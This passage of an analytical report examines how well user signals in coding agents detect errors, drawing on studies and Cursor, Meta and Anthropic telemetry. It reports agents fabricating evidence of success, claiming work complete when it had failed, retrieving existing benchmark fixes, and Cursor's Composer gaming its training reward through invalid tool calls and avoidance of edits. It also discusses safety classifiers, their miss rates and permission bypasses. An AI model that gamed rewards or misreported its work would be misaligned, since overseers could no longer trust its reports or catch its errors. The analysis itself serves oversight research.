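Dissanayake and colleagues recorded everything their participants did, so they could see where participants missed defects. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so a lack of checking was not the main problem. In 23, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. They understood that evidence in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other means.

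Participants therefore missed most of the errors because they never saw evidence of them. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds, which a participant could expose by testing a charge together with an equal refund. Testing a cancelled charge was also a relevant check, but it would have shown nothing wrong. In the five cases where participants had the evidence on screen and misread it, a log of their activity would have looked like careful review.

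Confidence ratings did not help tell the cases apart. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks with a rating where the defect remained. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied students using a code-completion tool with built-in attention checks. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. Both studies give some support to using the waiting times in Claude Code's permission records as evidence.

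Participants also fixed silent defects more often just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed, so this is at most a hint. If this pattern holds in real work, users will object more often after visible failures and will rarely object to a subtle error that follows a run of good work.

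### How long an error stays out of sight

Even attentive users can catch an error only if there is some sign of it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 1,184 failed runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests. Each step in a run was one piece of reasoning followed by one action. Human annotators, working from draft annotations by a language model, marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

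The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at step 7, the agent could no longer recover by about step 12, and the first visible sign appeared at about step 16. In one run, a command meant to enter the project's directory failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent built an entire website in the wrong directory, and no error message appeared until it tried to save the work to Git at step 23.

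The gap between the error and a visible sign of it is about nine steps, which Zhao and colleagues round to ten. This is the difference between two medians, so the typical delay within a run could be quite different. For example, the medians for the decisive error and the point of no return are five steps apart, but the median distance between them within a single run is one step. The median for visible signs also excludes runs that never showed one, which would make the problem worse than the nine-step figure suggests.

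A user who interrupts the agent at the first visible sign of an error would usually do so after the point of no return, meaning the point after which the agent didn't recover unaided. She can still restore the files, so the delay only wastes some work, unless one of the intervening steps has deleted data or changed a live system.

Users may also see trouble before any error message appears, because they know what they asked for. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters by having another model read the beginnings of runs and judge whether they had already passed the point of no return. The model caught 18.2% of the doomed runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. The improvement was largest for ignored requirements, where the share caught rose from 3% to 22%. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time but rarely came before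 the point of no return. A developer knows more about her project than that model did, though she probably reads far less of the output.

The runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the step numbers may not apply to current agents.

### When the agent reports that the work is done

Many users read only the final message. In 26% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after the point of no return. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on much longer work. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, and an agent has at least two hours for each request. Nine models attempted every task four times, and 65% of the requests failed.

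In 52% of the failed requests, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named specific gaps but stopped anyway. An unqualified report of completion was only weak evidence of success, since 57% of the requests with such a report had failed, compared with 65% of all requests.

Unqualified reports were a much better sign of success from some models than from others. When the report was unqualified, the chance of failure fell from 43% to 26% for Claude Opus 5.5, but only from 86% to 82% for Grok 4.7. A user who believed an unqualified report from Grok 4.7 would have been wrong about four times out of five.

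This benchmark counts a request as failed if the code fails even one hidden check or, in the optimisation tasks, if correct code runs no faster than the reference solution. Many of these failures would never harm anyone, but they do accumulate. Agents passed 70.2% of requests that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure, although some of that difference must come from harder tasks having more failures throughout.

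The agents had often tested their work, but against their own reading of the instructions. On a web-layout task, one agent's code passed every public test but sized certain elements wrongly. Only 2 of the public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. A user who reran the public tests would not have found the error.

People also tend to believe an agent's account of its own actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked for extra items in a food order and accepted a log entry's count of three items in the cart, although the browser showed two. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who missed an error felt more confident with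 the new display than with the old one.

### How predictable objections are

If objections followed stable rules, an analyst could estimate when a user would have objected and compare that with what the user did. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) come closest to testing this. They built simulated users from 89 recorded coding sessions, using what each person had asked for, accepted and rejected. They then replayed the sessions with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. Scored on goals met and messages needed, the agent that avoided them did better in 66.3% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance, so objections are evidently predictable to some extent.

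In about a third of the replays, the simulated user asked for something before the real user had, and in about a fifth, it left out a request that still applied.

Kim and colleagues also had 16 developers read simulated replies based on their own sessions. The developers said 49% of the replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% didn't. These ratings don't show whether the developers would have caught a given error. Three of them said the simulated user kept insisting on a point that they would have let go. A user who stops complaining may therefore have given up, even if the agent hasn't fixed the problem.

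The simulation treats everything the user didn't object to as accepted, including errors she missed.

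## Randomised tests in live products: retained code and dissatisfied replies

A company with a coding agent in daily use can test changes on real users instead of simulating them. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users or their requests to two versions of the product and compares the reactions. Cursor and Meta have both published results from such tests.

### Keep Rate

Heule and Katz's April 2026 post *Continually improving our agent harness* describes how Cursor tests changes to its harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools. One measure is Keep Rate, the share of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. It falls when users fix the agent's code by hand or ask the agent to fix it.

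Suppose the agent in the invoice session proposes 200 lines, and Cursor's measure counts lines:

| Time since the proposal | What has happened | Lines left | Keep Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The developer has deleted the 40-line helper module, and the agent has rewritten 10 lines of faulty rounding | 150 | 75% |
| 1 day | She has removed 20 lines of temporary logging | 130 | 65% |
| 1 week | She has reverted the commit because of the doubled tax | 0 | 0% |

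Only 10 of the 50 lines lost in the first hour were wrong. The lines that doubled the tax counted as kept until the revert, which removed every remaining line, including the correct ones. A short interval misses errors that take days to surface, while a long one includes more of the changes that any code goes through.

Many of those changes happen for reasons other than errors. The customer may want something different, or a colleague may reorganise the file. Developers ask for prototypes and debugging output that they plan to throw away, and some try two approaches and keep one. An automatic formatter can also make a line look new if the measure compares text exactly.

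### The user's next message

For its second measure, Cursor has a language model read the user's reply to the agent's initial output and judge whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz treat a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a pasted stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) as a reliable sign of failure.

The stack trace is better evidence than the user moving on, because it shows that the program crashed, whatever the user thought of the agent. The fault may still lie in older code. The invoice developer moved on from the tax calculation because she hadn't noticed the fault in it, and a user who gives up and closes the tool sends no reply. Heule and Katz also don't report checking the language model's readings against human judgement, whereas Baumann and colleagues did check their classifier this way.

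The satisfaction rate also depends on what people ask for. In *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, O'Keefe and Volkov describe a program that predicts whether a user will be satisfied with a turn. Users reacted positively to 96% of the turns it rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those it rated least likely. Users rarely ask for corrections after simple jobs such as making a commit. If those two rates held while a company's traffic shifted from 80% easy turns and 20% hard ones to an even split, overall satisfaction would fall from 91% to 83.5% without any change in the agent.

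### Why a difference is easier to trust than a rate

The share of code that developers keep can also rise over time because they check less of it. Hyrax (2026) cites a Cursor report in which the share of AI-generated code still present after 60 minutes rose from 76% to 81%, and takes this to mean that more code survives review. But in the same report, weekly output per developer grew from about 3,600 lines in January 2025 to 8,600 in May 2026, and developers who produce more than twice as much code may read less of it.

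Random assignment removes most of these alternative explanations. In a large enough test, both groups have about the same mix of beginners and experts, easy and hard tasks, and permission settings. If users also notice and report the same share of errors in both versions, and complain equally often about correct work, the earlier equation for the signal rate gives:

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) × (*o·d·a* − *f*)

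The difference in signal rates is then proportional to the difference in error rates. For example, suppose 50% of turns with an error and 10% of turns without one (*f*) draw a dissatisfied reply. Version 1 errs in 20% of turns and version 2 in 18%, so their dissatisfaction rates are 18.0% and 17.2%. An analyst who wrongly puts *f* at 12% would estimate version 1's error rate at 15.8%, more than four points too low. She would estimate the gap between the versions at 2.1 points, close to the true 2.0.

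These tests rely on the weak assumption that users notice the same share of errors in both versions. Random assignment balances differences between users, but how visible an error is also depends on the agent. A version with subtler errors can therefore still score better, as in the earlier example where the rejection rate fell while the error rate doubled. Permission settings can also diverge during the test if one version prompts people so often that they get annoyed and switch to auto mode.

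A null result is similarly ambiguous. When Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, Heule and Katz saw a negligible difference in quality and dropped the idea because of the cost. The two versions may have been equally good, or one may have been better in ways users didn't notice.

Rare, serious errors barely change these averages. If serious errors doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 turns and every one drew a complaint, the dissatisfaction rate would rise by about 0.01 percentage points. Detecting that reliably from a base of 17% would take more than 200 million turns in each group. Cursor handles hundreds of millions of requests a week, so it might be able to detect the change, but the result would look the same as a tiny increase in trivial complaints.

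Cursor uses alarms to catch faults that appear suddenly in the live product. It sorts failed tool calls by cause, with one class for calls the user aborted, and alerts its engineers when expected failures rise well above the usual level for that tool and model. Such an alarm could give early warning of a broken release, but Heule and Katz don't report how often a rise in aborted calls led them to a real fault.

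### Agreement with offline benchmarks

Offline benchmarks run an agent on fixed tasks without live users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's own coding model, gives four reasons why public benchmark scores track real usefulness only loosely:

- The tasks are too narrow, with many isolated bug fixes and puzzles.
- The prompts spell out far more than real users do.
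- Models may have seen the answers in training.
- The grading covers whether the code works, but not its readability, its cost or how the agent behaves during a session.

Agents can also look up answers during the test. Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions on the public benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

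Cursor therefore built CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. Its median task changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, but its median prompt is only 390 characters. The choice of benchmark affects how far apart models score. Composer 1.5 and Kimi K2.5 are less than a point apart on SWE-bench Multilingual (65.9 and 65.1) but eight points apart on CursorBench (44.2 and 36.0).

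That gap doesn't show which benchmark more closely matches users' responses. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor's Nate Schmidt says his team built CursorBench after public benchmark scores stopped matching how developers received new models. Heule and Katz write that even the best benchmarks only approximate real use. O'Keefe and Volkov use offline analysis to discard weak candidates, then test the rest on live traffic, which they consider the most representative test. None of them gives a figure for how closely offline scores match Keep Rate or satisfaction.

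Live traffic is a reasonable measure of usefulness but less clearly a good measure of errors, because hidden tests can catch faults in code that users are happy to keep. If a new version does better with users but worse on hidden tests, its errors may have become harder to notice.

### Wink: from disliked sessions to a live test

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) at Meta used complaints to decide which problems to look for, then tested whether correcting them reduced the need for human help. They first studied hundreds of sessions in which Meta's engineers had clicked "Dislike", and settled on three classes of misbehaviour: departing from the user's request, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly misusing tools.

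They then had a language model search for the same problems in roughly 42,900 agent runs sampled at random over five weeks, including runs that nobody had disliked. It found at least one problem in 29% of them. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, misused tools in 14%, made unrequested changes in 7% and got stuck in loops in 5%.

The 29% is not an estimate of how often the agent's code was wrong. The researchers sampled ordinary runs, which avoids counting only the cases that drew a complaint, but they still took their categories from complaints. None of the categories covers code that follows the request and looks right but gives wrong results, such as the doubled tax. The 29% also includes mistakes that did little more than waste time, and the researchers accepted classifiers that were right in as few as 80% of the cases they flagged.

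Wink is a second model that reads the agent's work in the background at regular intervals. When it detects one of these problems, it inserts advice, hidden from the user, into the agent's conversation. For 15 days, Meta split its live traffic in half and switched Wink on for one half.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Text processed per session, in tokens | −5.3% | 0.003 |
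| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Agent running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

Engineers stepped in about 4% less often with Wink than without it. Meta randomised the traffic, so Wink is the most likely cause of this small drop.

In a separate comparison on live traffic, Wink's advice reduced the share of checks that found a misbehaviour from 18.6% to 15.1%, a relative fall of 19%. If the advice had the same effect on misbehaviour in the main test, and interventions caused by misbehaviour fell in proportion, only about 23% of interventions (4.2 / 18.6) were due to the problems Wink detects. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments and relies on Wink's own detector to count misbehaviours. It suggests that most interventions had other causes, such as errors outside the three classes or users changing their minds.

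Fewer interventions are not always better. When an agent had strayed from the request, Wink's advice sometimes led it to stop and ask the user, which added user turns. Nanda and colleagues call the extra turns "not ideal" but consider the advice justified. An agent that continued without asking might have scored better on this measure.

The paper's most prominent result is that agents recovered from 90% of the misbehaviours that needed a single piece of advice. That figure has no comparison group, and some agents had recovered before the advice arrived. The live test didn't measure whether the finished code was more often correct.

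### Training on users' reactions

Cursor also uses users' reactions to train its models, starting with Tab, a feature that suggests the user's next edit. In a September 2025 post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing nothing when *p* is below 25%.

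The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790 and accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487, while the number of useful suggestions would hardly change. This is an improvement for an autocomplete tool, because bad suggestions are distracting. It also shows that a rejection rate can fall because the model attempts less.

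*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Composer trains mostly in simulated coding environments, but users are harder to simulate than computers. Cursor therefore deploys a version of the model, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and checks the result on CursorBench and other tests before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

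In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give the starting rates or margins of error. If the percentages are relative and 10% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied before, 9.7% would have been dissatisfied afterwards. Some of that improvement may have come from faster answers. Edit persistence and dissatisfied follow-ups also resemble the rewards used in training, so the test mainly confirms that training achieved its target. The same limitation applies to the results for Cursor's router, which chooses a model for each request. Cursor trained it to maximise user satisfaction and then reported 15% higher satisfaction than with Opus 4.8 alone.

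Jackson and colleagues give two examples of Composer gaining reward without doing better work. In one, Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but this reward never pushed the model to stop asking and start editing. The share of turns with edits would have kept falling, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

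Judged by Keep Rate alone, this would have looked like progress. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 95%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep half. Its Keep Rate is 86%. If it asks questions instead of making the risky edits, its Keep Rate rises to 95%, but users keep 76 edits instead of 86.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain in live training than on a benchmark, because users have work to do and are less forgiving. In their view, each attempt becomes a bug report, and a model that scores higher on a reward that truly captures what users want must be getting better. But the reward doesn't capture what users want when they fail to notice an error. Cursor could count the effects of both tricks, one on invalid calls and the other on the share of turns with edits. Errors that had merely become harder to spot would have no such countable effect.

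Speed adds to the problem because Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but the invoice developer didn't find the doubled tax until two days after her commit. By then the faulty code could have counted as a success in training, and Cursor could have released nine more versions of the model.

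## Product telemetry: rejections under different permission settings

Keep Rate and dissatisfied replies show how users react to work the agent has already done, whereas a rejection comes before the agent acts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported that users approved 97% of prompts and rejected 3%, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

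Neither post gives the number of prompts, the period they came from or the mix of permission settings behind them. The rejection rate fell by more than half in the five months between the two posts. A better agent could explain the drop, but Anthropic also introduced auto mode in that time, and more and more users wrote rules that approve commands automatically.

### Why users approve 97% of prompts

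Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes such a high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. We can't tell from the rate alone how much each explanation contributes. If 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, as in the earlier illustration, a user who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, while one who reads nothing approves 100%. Real users refuse about 300 in 10,000, far more than either of these users would. Unless dangerous commands are much more common than in the illustration, most refusals must be about something else, such as an edit the user didn't want.

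Automated reviewers are a useful comparison because they check every request and don't get tired. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether OpenAI's Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work without asking. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar reviewer in Cursor.

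| Product | Who decides | What they decide on | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Users | Permission prompts | 3% |
| Claude Code | Users | Plans | 39% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic staff | Classifier | Harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls | 0.4% |
| Codex, OpenAI staff | Second agent | Actions outside the sandbox | About 1% (7 of 720) |
| Cursor | Classifier | Actions that need a judgement in context | About 4% |

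These reviewers approve at least 96% of what they see, so a 97% approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are inattentive. The comparison is loose because the products request approval for different actions: Claude Code's Manual mode does so for ordinary file edits, while Codex does so only when an action would leave the sandbox. Company policy can also change the rate substantially. According to Gomes and McPeak, some of Cursor's enterprise customers previously saw about 40% of actions blocked.

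OpenAI, GitHub, Cursor and Google do not appear to have published how often their users reject permission prompts. The closest figure comes from OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues ran their reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. Because the sample contains only approvals, it can't show how often users refuse requests or whether the reviewer would refuse the same ones. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains the approval settings for agents in its VS Code editor, and Google's *View AI developer tools metrics* explains which usage figures a customer's administrators can see, but neither gives rejection rates.

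Watching or asking users gives better evidence of clicking through. In the planted-command experiment, testers declined only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is accurate, a rejection rate for delete commands alone would be more informative than one that mixes them with routine test runs.

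Some users read the prompt and still can't judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Cursor's reviewer can open the script before deciding, which a user would have to stop and do by hand.

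Both of Anthropic's explanations are therefore probably right. Most prompts are harmless, and users also overlook many of the dangerous ones.

### Why users reject 39% of plans

Anthropic cites the 39% as a sign that users scrutinise plans more than single commands. They may well do so, but rejecting a plan, unlike rejecting a command, is also the normal way to revise it. A user who picks "No, keep planning" then tells the agent what to change, as the invoice developer did.

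If users send every plan back until they are satisfied, a 39% rejection rate means about two rejected drafts for every three approved plans. A user who sends a plan back five times contributes five rejections, assuming Anthropic counts each draft.

A plan also contains many decisions. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one step, the same as her rejection rate for commands, and rejects the plan if she objects to any step. With 16 independent steps, she would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans. Objections to steps in the same plan are probably correlated, so reaching 39% would take more than 16 steps. Even so, much of the gap between 3% and 39% could exist because a plan gives users more to object to than a single command does.

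The people and tasks differ too. Developers probably ask for a plan when a job is large or unclear, which is also when misunderstandings are most likely. Users can correct a plan without rejecting it, by editing it in a text editor and then approving it. Some approvals may be accidental. Shift+Tab normally switches between permission settings, but Anthropic warns that pressing it while a plan awaits approval approves the plan.

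Users reject a plan before the agent writes any code, so the rejection gives earlier warning than almost any other signal. But it mostly concerns the approach, and a dangerous command may not appear in the plan. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users indicate whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Until vendors record that difference, analysts should at least track rejected plans and rejected commands separately.

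### How rules and settings remove the chance to reject

Many users have set Claude Code to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 62% had either bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

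The rules are often very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data to a server. It is unclear from the post whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule has a rule this broad; otherwise, about 24% of all users do.

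Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with approvals switched off.

A rule that automatically approves some commands can raise the rejection rate while reducing the number of rejections. For example, an agent might ask a developer to approve 100 shell commands, 60 of them in Python. If she rejects one Python command and two others, the rejection rate is 3%. If she then allows all Python commands and the agent proposes the same commands again, she sees 40 prompts and rejects two, a rate of 5%. The agent is no worse than before, but the Python command she would have rejected now runs.

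The 3% is an average over all prompts, so users without rules, who see more prompts, have more weight in it, and users who bypass prompts have almost none. The 25% is a share of sessions, so if sessions with prompts bypassed run longer than others, they may contain more than a quarter of all actions.

Anthropic says the share of users with these rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, it would rise by 13 points in a quarter, enough to distort a comparison of rejections between quarters.

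The mishaps in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggest that the lost permission prompts matter. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of those the tool had approved the action automatically, so the user had no prompt to reject before the damage occurred. The reports don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because they include only sessions in which something went wrong.

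### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared how often serious harm occurred with manual approval and with auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm:

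| Score | Meaning | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Production-level harm | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate deletions the user ordered from those the agent decided on. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

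These figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic hasn't published how often the pipeline flags sessions under each setting. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, 10,000 manual sessions would include 6.3 with serious flagged harm and 10,000 auto mode sessions would include 7.2. Auto mode has the higher rate across all sessions if the pipeline flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen just because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more actions.

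The comparison also didn't randomly assign users to settings, so other differences between the groups could have affected the result. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and users chose whether to turn it on. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves would have kept their riskiest work under manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Users of auto mode may instead have given their agents longer and more ambitious tasks, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. The agents may also have differed, since auto mode doesn't support some older Claude models.

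In a manual session, an allow-rule may have let a harmful action through without the user approving it at a prompt. This could be common, since half of command-line users have written an allow-rule. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well people review commands, and it doesn't include data on rejections. Anthropic could learn more about rejections from the same sessions by counting how many harmful sessions included one before the harm, and comparing that with flagged sessions that turned out to be harmless.

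### What the switch to auto mode does to a series

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default on every plan by November 12.

The change reached users at different times, depending on their installed version of Claude Code, and those who had already chosen another default could keep it. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Recorded rejections will therefore probably decline over several months rather than drop sharply in mid-August, and a gradual decline is easier to mistake for an improvement in the agent.

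The next table shows the effect for an invented company with 1,000 sessions a month. In both months, each Manual session has 30 prompts, and users reject 3% of them. Auto mode averages one prompt every five sessions, and users reject a quarter of those prompts. The agent makes the same errors throughout.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Manual sessions | 700 | 150 |
| Auto mode sessions | 0 | 600 |
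| Sessions with prompts bypassed | 300 | 250 |
| Permission prompts | 21,000 | 4,620 |
| Rejections by users | 630 | 165 |
| Rejections per prompt | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Sessions with a classifier denial | 0 | 60 |

The number of rejections falls by 74% while the rate per prompt rises, so a manager would think the agent had improved or got slightly worse depending on which measure they followed.

The prompts that remain in auto mode also cover different actions. The user must still approve some external tools, and Claude Code asks for permission the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the working directories. A user who answers "No" to that prompt may only want to keep her files private. The prompts that return after repeated classifier blocks concern actions the classifier has already flagged as dangerous, so a rejection is more likely to be justified. But approving the action also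 turns auto mode back on, which gives a busy user a reason to say yes.

Classifier denials take the place of many human rejections. The payroll company Gusto reports at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May, and the last row of the table is based on this figure. Classifier denials are probably a more precise sign of danger than human rejections. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about 48, and 8 of those denials would be correct, a precision of 17%. Under the same assumption, users' rejections had a precision of about 0.45%. The classifier's 17% miss rate is uncertain because, with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

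Denials can't replace the other information in user rejections, however. The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, or that go beyond what the user authorised. It isn't designed to block a clumsy refactoring or faulty rounding. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

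Changes to the classifier can also alter the number of denials over time, even if the agent stays the same. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by November it ran on Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic has added blocking rules in several versions and strengthened the classifier after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Claude Code also denies some actions because the safety check failed to return a verdict, so technical faults can look like a rise in dangerous behaviour.

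### Splitting the data by setting

An analyst should match each decision to the permission setting in force at the time, because the setting can change during a session. Users can change it with a keystroke. Since version 2.1.247, many prompts for shell commands also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so one approval can end the prompts for the rest of the session.

For each setting, the analyst needs the number of actions, prompts and human rejections. Prompts per action show how often users had a chance to object, and rejections per prompt show how often they did. The analyst should count classifier denials separately, along with cases in which a user later allows a blocked action, because these overrides may reveal false alarms. Within Manual mode, the analyst should also separate users with broad allow-rules from those without, which requires checking their settings as well as their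 telemetry.

Runs without a user present belong in another group. From version 2.1.302, scripted runs and programs built on Anthropic's developer kit start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another setting. Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval if no rule or program approves it. A company that adds a nightly script could therefore record far more "rejections" even though nobody objected to an action.

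Missing data can also look like a change in behaviour. Claude Code exports telemetry only if someone turns it on, and Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.217 a developer's own settings could send some of it to a server other than the employer's.

The staggered introduction of auto mode allows a better comparison than a before-and-after chart. Between mid-August and the later change for Enterprise customers, Anthropic could have compared the change in errors on plans that had switched with the change on plans that hadn't. If errors in both groups had followed parallel trends before August, any new gap would be a reasonable estimate of the default's effect. The error counts would have to come from a record independent of rejections, since rejections depend directly on the setting.

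A single company usually has everyone on one plan, so it can't make this comparison. It can instead track developers who stay in Manual mode and keep the same rules, which gives it an unbroken series of human rejections. These developers are not typical, and they may read prompts more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. If this group's rejection rate jumps after a model update, the company has a reason to audit the new model's work, but it shouldn't assume the same rate applies to everyone else.

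## Product telemetry: interruptions, experience and expertise

Users who no longer approve each action can still stop the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best public data on this shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

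Anthropic explains both trends by a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, interruptions gradually become a more useful signal than rejections as users gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the same figures, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Calling the increase small or large is defensible, since it is 4 percentage points, or 80% in relative terms.

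### Other explanations for the rise

Switching to automatic approval is unlikely to account for the whole increase. Suppose the interruption rate depends only on whether users have to approve actions, and that sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns. Users would then have to interrupt 1% of turns in manually approved sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones for the average to be 5% when 20% of sessions are auto-approved and 9% when 40% are. A gap that large is hard to believe, so something else probably changed too. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have better instincts about when to step in, but several other causes would produce the same increase.

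Experienced users may interrupt more often because they take on harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic mentions in a footnote. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, users interrupted more often when the goal was more complex. If the agent makes more mistakes on harder tasks, experienced users could interrupt more without noticing a larger share of its mistakes.

Longer turns would have a similar effect, because Anthropic counts interruptions per turn. If a user is equally likely to interrupt at every second of a turn and stops 5% of one-minute turns, they will stop 9% of turns that last 1 minute 50 seconds. Turn lengths vary much more than that in GitHub Copilot, where *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) found that the median turn lasted 63 seconds and one in ten lasted more than six and a half minutes.

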